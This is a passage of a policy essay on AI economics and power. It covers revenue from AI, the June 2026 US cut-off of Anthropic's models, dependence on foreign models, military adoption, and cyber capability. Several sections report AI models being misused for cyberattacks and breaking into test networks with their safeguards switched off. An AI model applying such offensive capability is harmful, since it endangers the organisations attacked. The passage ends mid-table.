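Defenders of ownership reply that current sales fund future chips and models. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about as much as the six Chinese firms earn in a year. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts Chinese investment in AI at 15 to 20 per cent of the American level. This is a serious reply, because a country that only uses AI depends on others to keep improving it.

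But investors have paid for much of the expansion. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than ten times as much as all Chinese AI start-ups together. The investors expect large profits. If they are as wrong as investors were in the late 1990s, they will have paid for cheap AI for everyone, including users in countries that invested nothing.

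Spending every pound on staying ahead can also ruin the leader, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo show with the British company EMI. EMI invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, and its engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979. By 1980 the company needed rescuing because it had reinvested its scanner revenue in competing with its rivals. British hospitals could still scan patients with other companies' machines.

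Foreign sales are a clearer national gain. When an American firm pays an American lab, the money only moves between American companies, while a payment from a German firm adds to American income. If half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's $105 billion in revenue came from abroad, those foreign sales would equal less than 0.2 per cent of American output, before subtracting the cost of foreign-made chips. That share is small today, but it would become significant if revenue kept tripling every year. Some of the eventual profit would also go to foreign shareholders.

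Governments tax wages and sales as well as profits. A government that collects a quarter of all extra output would get $75 billion a year from a 1 per cent rise in a $30 trillion economy. At the American corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, the labs would owe that much only if they made about $357 billion in profit, more than three times their August revenue.

The whole argument could fail if AI agents replace workers. Most past inventions made workers more productive, and workers kept part of the gain as higher wages. An AI agent that replaces a worker lets its owner charge anything up to the wage it saves. Suppose a clerk's work is worth $50,000 a year and an imported agent does it for $30,000. If the clerk finds another job that is just as productive, the country is $20,000 better off. If the clerk finds none, the country produces the same output but sends $30,000 of it abroad, which leaves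 it poorer. A country with its own labs would at least keep most of the payment at home and could tax it to support the clerk.

Competition weakens this reply as well. If several labs sell equally good agents, the price falls towards the cost of running them, perhaps $3,000 instead of $30,000, and the loss shrinks too. In *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?*, Smith (2025) noted that stock markets did not expect AI companies to earn limitless profits, and credited this to competition. That was in August 2025, before coding agents multiplied the labs' revenue. But even if many labs compete, scarce chips could keep the price of agents high, and most of the money would then go to chip makers and data centre owners.

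### Two countries

Suppose two countries each produce $10 trillion a year. One has all the labs but adopts AI slowly, so AI raises its output by 1 per cent, or $100 billion. The other has no labs but adopts faster and gains 2 per cent, or $200 billion. The labs charge every user a fixed share of the gain. Displaced workers all find equally productive jobs, and running the models costs nothing.

| | Lab country's gain | Adopter's gain |
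|---|---|---|
| Labs charge 10% | $120 billion | $180 billion |
| Labs charge 25% | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| Labs charge 40% | $180 billion | $120 billion |
| Labs charge 10%, and the adopter is no faster | $110 billion | $90 billion |
| Labs charge 10%, and other countries gain $1 trillion | $220 billion | $180 billion |

In the first row, the lab country keeps its own $100 billion gain, because what its firms pay the labs stays in the country, and it earns $20 billion from the adopter. The adopter still gains more than the lab country as long as the labs charge less than a quarter of the gain. Consumers seem to pay well under that share for chatbots, but nobody has a good estimate for businesses.

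The last row fits the argument least well, because a lab can sell to the whole world, while a country can adopt AI only within its own borders. At a price of 10 per cent, the lab country catches up once other countries gain $600 billion from AI. Running costs raise that threshold considerably. If half of the labs' revenue went on foreign chips and other imports, it would be $1.5 trillion.

The adopter also has to use AI more widely than the leader does. By Microsoft's count, the share of people using AI in Singapore is about twice that in the United States, although light use of chatbots may not bring twice the gain in output. A smaller share of people use AI in China than in the United States, and China's labs earn a tenth as much as American ones. To gain more than the United States relative to its size, China would have to use AI in its factories and offices much more widely than it has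 so far.

An adopter can protect itself by keeping the market competitive. Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that Europe and other middle powers jointly fund an open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier. They think this is affordable because Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier even though private AI investment in China was only $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $286 billion in the United States. A reader of their essay objected that if models are becoming a cheap commodity, Europe has no reason to pay for another one. That objection is fair as long as Chinese labs keep giving away good models, but the shared model is insurance in case they stop or a supplier refuses to sell.

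## Power over countries that depend on foreign AI

When a country's AI suppliers can refuse to sell abroad, its government gains a kind of power that does not depend on how much AI raises output at home. If another country's ministries, banks and power companies rely on American models, the US government can threaten to take the models away, limit who may use them, or learn from what people ask them. This power can matter even where the sales earn little.

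Farrell and Newman (2019) developed the general theory in *Weaponised interdependence*, before chatbots were in wide use. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because a newcomer gains most by joining where others already are. Businesses build the hubs to save money, but a government with authority over a hub can use it to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or to collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one person could watch everyone else).

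One of their two main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its European allies, acting together, could obtain information from SWIFT and shut countries out of it. With the internet, the United States could get information from American companies but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. A government therefore needs both a hub and the legal tools to use it.

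### Chips, clouds and models

The two effects differ a good deal between the things a country can import:

| Import | How the supplier can cut it off | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse new ones (those already delivered keep working) | Who bought them, but usually not what they compute |
| Cloud computing | Close the account within hours | Who rents how much, and when |
| Closed models | Block the user within hours | Questions, files and answers |
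| Open-weight models on the country's own chips | Withhold later versions | Almost nothing |

Owners replace AI chips and servers every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, so a chip embargo does its damage slowly. The developer of a closed model can cut off access within hours, and can monitor how people use the model until then.

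Seeing how foreign users use a model can be valuable to its provider. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, it would not have revealed its targets and methods to an American company. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help it catch misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

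The company holds those records, and the US government needs a legal order or the company's help to see them. That requirement may not do much to reassure a European diplomat who is deciding whether to upload a draft treaty.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 and the more specialised Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The European Union had been offered access to Mythos only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Two weeks after the shutdown, Washington let Anthropic reopen Mythos, but only to selected American companies and agencies. Fable 5 came back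 after 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

No government had used export controls to block access to an AI model before, and the legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that American export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use software on American servers. Anthropic still complied at once. The United States has thus shown that it can cut off access to AI models, which Farrell and Newman thought it could not do with the internet. A court might still limit this power.

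The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the US order cutting off access to Fable should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts support this, since the US government was worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards and demanded nothing from Europe in return for restoring access. The episode showed that the United States can cut off its allies, but it was not coercion, which also requires a demand that the other side can meet.

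The United Arab Emirates is a better example of bargaining. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in order to get American chips and a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus.

### A bank and a cyber defence agency

A threat to withhold AI is strong when there are few suppliers, switching is expensive, and the second-best model will not do. What matters about suppliers is how many governments control them. A customer who can choose between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still depends on Washington alone. The other two conditions fit into a rough formula:

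harm = savings lost while switching + (monthly loss from using the second-best model × remaining months of the cut-off)

A bank might save $1 million a month by using a foreign model to draft letters and summarise contracts. If it could switch in a day to a replacement that does the work 98 per cent as well, a year-long cut-off would cost it about $33,000 for the lost day and $240,000 for the worse model, little more than 2 per cent of its yearly savings. No government would change its foreign policy over a loss that small. If the bank had built the model into dozens of systems and needed six months to switch, it would lose about $6.1 million, or half its yearly savings.

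In June, Anthropic's older models kept working, so customers did not even have to change providers. Some businesses still stopped mid-task because they had built the two withdrawn models into their daily operations.

A cyber defence agency might be able to switch as quickly as the bank but lose far more afterwards. Attackers may have a better model than the replacement, and the agency needs to find weaknesses before they do. In July 2026 the British and American governments' testing institutes compared Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, with leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

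| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent browser flaws on which it gained full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated network attack, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

An agency that had to use K3 instead could have missed many of the flaws that an attacker with a closed model would find. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the June restrictions, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

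Even over this agency, the leverage is weaker than the table suggests. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models. Moonshot has since released a stronger model, so K3's scores are probably a poor guide to today's gap. Much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and deciding what to patch first, does not need a frontier model, and most intruders still get in through unpatched software and default passwords.

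Cutting off access would also be awkward for the United States. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the agencies with the most to lose are in friendly countries.

### Selling the whole stack

The US government wants more countries to depend on American AI. The stated aim of its export programme is to reduce the world's reliance on AI from adversaries, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Companies form consortia that offer the whole AI "stack" of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department picked the first 33 consortia in November 2026 and now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". American diplomats will present the packages as a menu, and those that buyers choose will get faster export reviews and priority for federal financing, according to *Salesforce joins the American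 SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

A complete package makes it harder to switch suppliers, because a ministry that buys its data system, security and applications from one consortium has to replace or reconnect all of them. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for single deals without the full stack, and these deals are easier for the customer to leave.

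Selection also brings government support but no export contract, according to *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (IANS, 2026). In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) want the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. That is a good test of the agreement with Qatar, which allows exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). If Qatar would have bought the chips anyway, what Washington gains depends on the conditions it attached.

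### Chinese models that anyone may run

Chinese labs, by contrast, offer foreign governments a model they can keep. Singapore's national model, K2-Think from the Emirates and a model published by the city of Rio de Janeiro all build on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* The Emirates thus use both American chips and a Chinese model.

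Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, the marketplace for models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. This is a striking change, but it does not mean that 61 per cent of the world's AI use is Chinese:

- OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare and switch models. It misses people who use ChatGPT directly, companies with their own contracts, and anyone who runs a model on private servers.
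- The figure counts tokens, and cheap models attract bulk work. If Chinese models cost a tenth as much per token, 61 per cent of the tokens would account for only about 14 per cent of the spending.
- Many of the developers may be American, so the figure is not a measure of use abroad.

Download counts are better evidence of what developers are trying out or building on than of how much a model is used. One download may serve a million people or nobody, and automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly. The think tank CEPA writes that China already has a larger share of the global AI market, but this is hard to reconcile with revenue, since the leading Chinese firms earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

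China gains influence when its models are widely used. Developers who start with Qwen learn its tools and have a reason to try the next version. Qwen's maker also decides what the model is trained on and how it answers political questions by default, although users can retrain it. Foreign officials who have had a good experience with one Chinese product may be more willing to buy others.

But Alibaba cannot switch off a copy that runs in Singapore or read what people type into it. If Beijing stopped Chinese labs from publishing new weights, Singapore would keep the model it has and fall behind gradually, with time to find another. Open weights therefore give China little of either effect that Farrell and Newman describe. China would get both from customers who use the same models through Chinese companies' own servers.

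The United States may have more power than China to cut people off from Chinese models. Kimi K3 is so large that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, so most customers rent access from hosting companies, many of them American. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A Brazilian firm that chose K3 to avoid depending on the United States could still lose access if its host were located there.

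### Europe and the middle powers

A government can avoid this by storing the weights and running them on its own chips. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, so 64 chips would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million. An installation of that size could serve only a limited number of people, but almost any state could afford one as an emergency fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough capacity for a government's sensitive work and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

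A single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts. The EU has less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute and wants to add more by building "gigafactories", large computing centres with about 100,000 chips each. The European Commission now plans seven, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Together they would hold about 700,000 chips, while the American company SpaceXAI already has some 550,000 at its Colossus 2 site.

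Delay may be a bigger problem than money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 42 months from approval to operation in Germany, compared with 24 in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates. In their model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. When they wrote in June 2026, more than a year after the gigafactories were announced, construction had not begun.

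One proposal is for democracies to pool their energy, capital and supply chains. Because the coalition would include the United States, it would reduce dependence on China more than dependence on the United States. It could still give the other members some leverage, because a country that hosts an American company's data centre has legal authority over the building and the chips inside.

Many national projects shift dependence instead of ending it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70 per cent of sovereign AI projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. Even so, a country that owns American chips is less exposed than one that rents a model, because it can keep using the chips through a dispute. Some countries can also threaten to retaliate. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which leads the world in the machines that make advanced chips, and China refines about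 90 per cent of the world's rare earths.

### Does using the lever wear it out?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that every cut-off gives other countries a reason to find substitutes. Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, supports their argument. Europe built it despite decades of alliance with the United States, which used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. European and American banks also created SWIFT as a substitute in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by what is now Citibank.

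A cut-off can persuade a government to pay for a substitute even if it causes little damage. Suppose a sudden loss of foreign AI would cost a country $20 billion, and a substitute that prevented the loss would cost $1 billion a year. The substitute is worth buying if the chance of a cut-off in any year is above 5 per cent. A government that put the chance at 1 per cent in May 2026 and 10 per cent in July would have switched from rejecting the substitute to wanting it, even though the June outage lasted less than three weeks.

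The evidence from June is weaker than Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest. They describe three releases in the following days as responses to the ban: a new open-weight model from Z.AI, Rio's model, and one from the Japanese lab Sakana, which advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Developers cannot build such models in a few days, so the ban can explain the marketing and perhaps the timing, but not the decision to develop them. There is also no clear sign that customers left. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue was still growing fast in August, though the companies could still have lost business abroad.

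Chip controls offer a longer test, since Washington tightened them sharply in October 2022. Graylin says the American lead in models has since shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have undermined the controls. Relaxing the controls did not bring the old dependence back. When Washington again allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its labs from buying it, even though it was better than the Chinese chips they could get.

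But the lead in models might have shrunk faster without the controls, so a smaller lead does not show that they failed. The controls apply directly to chips, where China has found no adequate substitute in four years and Huawei's output is still tiny next to Nvidia's. China was also subsidising its chip industry well before 2022, so the controls cannot be the only cause of what it has built.

The objection is therefore much stronger for models than for chips. A bank can replace a model in a day and a government can download one in a week, while China may need another decade to make competitive chips. Customers who switch from an American model to one on their own servers also take their data with them, so each time Washington uses the chokepoint, it loses some of its ability to monitor foreign users.

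## From a better model to military force

A government can cut off a foreign customer's access to a model within hours, but using AI to make its own armed forces better at fighting takes far longer. An army has to fit AI into networks, rules and habits it built for other purposes, and mistakes can kill people. Political scientists' studies of how armed forces adopted earlier inventions suggest which military uses of AI will come quickly.

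### Money and the ability to reorganise

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz asked why some military innovations spread to many countries and others to only a few. Under Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, a state must be able to pay for an innovation, which is easier if civilian industry already makes most of the parts. The state must also be able to change how it recruits, trains and fights, which is harder for an old military service that defines its main task narrowly and rarely experiments. The book's cases include battleships, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide attacks.

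Carriers require a lot of both. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918 but later fell behind in using carriers. Also in 1918, the new Royal Air Force took over the navy's aircraft, and it kept control of them until the late 1930s. Few naval officers could make a career in flying. The US Navy tested carrier tactics in war games and yearly exercises, and from 1926 American law required carrier captains to be aviators. In November 1940 Britain attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto with 21 aircraft from one carrier. A year later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with about 350 aircraft from six carriers.

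AI is cheap by military standards, and companies already develop it for civilian customers, so on cost alone the theory predicts that it will spread fast. The organisational demands depend on the use. An army that uses a model to summarise reports has to change very little, while one that lets software choose targets has to rethink who gives orders and who answers for mistakes. A country could keep a long lead in the second kind of use, but that lead would depend more on its officers than on its labs.

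### What electricity did to armed forces

AI has far more military uses than an aircraft carrier, so *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares it with electricity. Electricity brought many modest improvements, such as searchlights, radio and naval guns that a crew could aim and fire from one central position. It did not produce the electric rays that experts in the 1890s expected to destroy whole armies.

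These changes took decades. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers feared losing their authority at sea. Much of the military benefit came through civilian industry. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and by the end of the war its factories, helped by cheap electric power, were making 30,000 a year.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia jammed Japanese radio signals as early as 1904, but its electrical industry was weak and depended on foreign parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders and captured about 100,000 men.

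Russia's general poverty might also explain this failure. Ding and Dafoe answer that Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, which are not a general-purpose technology. This is weak evidence against the poverty explanation, because a poor country can build 18 good submarines in a few shipyards but be unable to equip a whole army with telephones. Russia's submarines also relied on German diesel engines.

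Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects could take until about the 2050s. But some military uses of electricity mattered much sooner. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had radio by 1900, and in the First World War Britain broke German ciphers and tracked German ships by their radio signals. It could do this without first electrifying its whole army. So the slow timetable can be right for armed forces as a whole and still be misleading about a few important uses.

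### From release to an analyst's desk

Intelligence analysis could be an early use, because the work is mostly reading and writing. Suppose an agency wants a new model to search intercepted messages and satellite reports for signs that a foreign army is preparing to move. The agency first needs a contract and a budget. It has to install the model on secure servers with enough AI chips, because secret networks have no connection to the public internet. It then has to connect databases that follow different secrecy rules, without letting the model show analysts material they are not cleared to see.

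Testers try the model on past cases whose outcomes they know. They also have to check whether an enemy could fool it with planted reports. Commanders must decide which actions a model's summary may justify. A summary might justify sending a drone for a closer look but not bombing a building. Analysts need training in when to distrust the model.

Most of this work is necessary only once. The months below are assumptions, and the steps follow one another:

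| Step | First system | Replacing the model later |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and budget | 8 months | None |
| Secure servers and networks | 6 months | 1 month |
| Access to data | 6 months | None |
| Testing | 4 months | 1 month |
| Rules and training | 4 months | 1 month |
| Total | 28 months | 3 months |

If a rival's models are seven months behind but it already has a working system, it can field each model ten months after the leader's labs release the equivalent. A leader starting from nothing waits 28 months. Once both countries have working systems, the leader's advantage returns to seven months.

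The United States has already built much of this. Anthropic and the data company Palantir announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks. In February 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) described Claude as the first frontier model on those networks and listed intelligence analysis among its uses. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it opened GenAI.mil, a service that offers commercial chatbots to its whole staff. A strategy memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in January 2026 set a target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. Claude supported operations in Iran soon afterwards, about a year and a half after the Palantir announcement, which does not fit the slow view well.

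The evidence on China is thinner. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen procurement notices from Chinese military bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek's models. The state arms maker Norinco had also shown a vehicle that used DeepSeek to drive itself in support of combat troops. Procurement notices show what an army wants to buy, which may be very different from what its units use. In a 2024 review of dozens of Chinese journal articles, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University found that Chinese defence experts were worried about poor data, weak networks and too little testing. China has also not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have had little chance to learn from combat. The United States is probably ahead in military use, but this is hard to confirm because China would hide its best systems.

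### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Private companies own the American models and can attach conditions to their use. Anthropic's contracts ruled out using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. On 24 February he met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and in early March the Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days.

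The Pentagon argues that elected governments wage war and answer for it, so a supplier should have no veto. It also argues that a limit in a contract might stop an operation halfway. "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms," wrote its spokesman, Sean Parnell, according to the news site Common Dreams. Parnell also said the Pentagon does not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or to build weapons that act without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported.

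According to Fortune (2026), Amodei argued that frontier models were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and lacked the judgement of trained soldiers. He also worried that AI could aid surveillance by combining scattered pieces of data, each harmless and legal to buy, into a detailed picture of a person's life. He pointed out that the Pentagon had called Anthropic both a security risk and essential to national security.

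If both sides meant what they said, their dispute was about who decides what the Pentagon may do in future, since they hardly disagreed about what it should do at present. If the government changes the law or reads it more broadly, a promise to obey the law allows more than before, but a contract with named limits would still bind the Pentagon. The Pentagon can reasonably object to being bound by a company, and a supplier can reasonably refuse to sell its product for a purpose it thinks the product is unfit for.

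The courts have split over the designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in California blocked a parallel designation under a different law (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the main one by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Every developer that updates its models has that ability, so the same reasoning could apply to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings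 in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

In April, the trade publication MeriTalk reported that, in practice, contractors could not use Claude in work for the Pentagon, but other agencies could still use it. The Pentagon can buy from other American labs, so it has probably lost more through disruption than through weaker models. Still, it allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which is about the low end of Wang's estimate of the American lead.

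China's government is unlikely to have this problem. Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, and the army can download an open-weight model without anyone's permission. The government may therefore be able to use its models more freely, though the models are weaker.

### Cyber operations

The slow view is hardest to support for cyber operations. An attacker needs no new ships or factories, a few hundred specialists can do the work, and the target is often already online. Models have also improved very fast at these operations.

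In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and its makers left no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

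The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public can do with these models. That matters less for national power, since an intelligence agency might get a version without safeguards. A second tester, Irregular, found clearer limits. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which uses real software and hardware, the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult class.

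Chinese models have also improved quickly since July 2026, when Shen reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on hacking tasks and American models averaged 76.2. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent in October on a hacking test where K3 had scored 33. It did so even though Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. If the two tests are the same, as K3's similar scores suggest, a Chinese lab passed the July American average in three months. American models have also improved since July.

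AISI's estimates help convert a lag in months into a difference in capability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that AISI measures the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a lag of six or seven months, close to Epoch AI's averages for models in general, means the leader's models can handle tasks 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as the follower's (2^(6/4.7) to 2^(7/4.7)). If the leader's model can handle tasks that take an expert ten hours, the follower's can handle tasks that take about four. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were six to ten months behind in cyber tasks, and it later measured smaller gaps.

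### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Unreleased models may give the leader a further advantage. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, do not have them. Both companies told the US government first and are keeping their methods secret.

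A weakness in widely used cryptography could be more useful to an intelligence agency than thousands of ordinary software flaws. An agency that has stored another country's encrypted messages could perhaps use it to read them years later, even after that country changes its systems. No outsider has said how practical such an attack would be.

The advantage is also fragile. Two labs found weaknesses independently, so a third may too, and researchers elsewhere now know there is something to find. The US government has responded by urging everyone to switch to the newer standards, which will also protect its rivals if they switch. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

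### Is a lead of months enough?

A lead of months helps a country defend itself by giving it time to repair its systems before a rival has an equally good model. In June 2026, intelligence officials from the Five Eyes, a partnership of the United States and four English-speaking allies, warned that the timeline for serious AI attacks was "not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, said there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

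The speed of repair matters as much as the length of the window. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a country's systems, and the country fixes a constant share of the remaining ones each month. The table shows how many are left when the rival catches up:

| Lead over the rival | Fixing 15% a month | Fixing 30% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 614 | 343 |
| 7 months | 321 | 82 |
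| 12 months | 142 | 14 |

A country that fixes flaws quickly and has a three-month lead ends up about as safe as one that fixes them slowly and has a seven-month lead. This calculation leaves out flaws that only the next model will find, and some equipment never gets fixed. A water plant, for example, may run the same controller for 20 years because nobody can safely switch it off.

A brief advantage in cyberattack can have effects that outlast it. An agency that breaks into a network in March may leave a hidden way back in, and fixing the original flaw in June will not remove it. A lead of months is therefore very useful to spies, but it is less clear that it wins wars. Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on the day it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, by attacking a network that the Ukrainian army used. Ukraine found other ways to communicate, and the Russian advance on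 Kyiv failed.

### Drones, ships and distance

The outcome of a long war also depends on how fast each side can replace its losses. Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024. A US Navy estimate made public in 2023 put China's shipbuilding capacity, by tonnage, at more than 200 times that of the United States. Most Chinese yards build merchant ships, so the figure exaggerates the gap in warship production, but China could convert some of those yards in a war.

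A simple model from 1916 shows why numbers are hard to offset with quality. The engineer Frederick Lanchester reasoned that when every unit can fire at any enemy unit, a force's strength is

individual effectiveness × (number of units)².

Suppose one side has 10,000 drones that are twice as effective as the other side's 30,000. With drones counted in units of 10,000, the two sides' strengths are 2 × 1² = 2 and 1 × 3² = 9. The smaller force would need drones nine times as effective to match the larger one. If each drone can only fight one opponent at a time, strength grows in proportion to numbers, and the ratio narrows to 2 to 3.

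AI can improve effectiveness by roughly that factor. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that software that guides Ukrainian drones over the last stretch to their targets, when jamming cuts them off from their pilots, raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. But this software runs on a small, cheap chip in the drone, and a country does not need a frontier model to build it. China makes most of the world's commercial drones and could install similar software on huge numbers of them.

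Frontier models might eventually help with production itself, as electricity did. That would take longer, because American firms use AI least in factory work. AI also cannot shorten the distance from California to Taiwan, which is more than 10,000 kilometres, while the Chinese coast is about 130 kilometres from the island at the narrowest point. Better planning can save fuel and cargo space, but American ships would still need weeks to cross the Pacific.

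### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons set a firmer limit, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities after suffering a first strike can deter an enemy with far better AI. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in January 2025, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile. Even a small part of China's force would do terrible damage.

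Some scholars think technology is weakening this protection. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate missiles and better sensors were making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. AI could make them easier still to find by picking out missile trucks in large numbers of satellite images, or a submarine's faint traces in ocean data. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani disagree in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), arguing that an attacker would have to find and hit nearly all of the defender's nuclear forces at once, and that the defender can use AI too, for instance to place decoys.

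The arithmetic favours the defender. Suppose a country has 200 mobile launchers and the attacker's chances against each are independent:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
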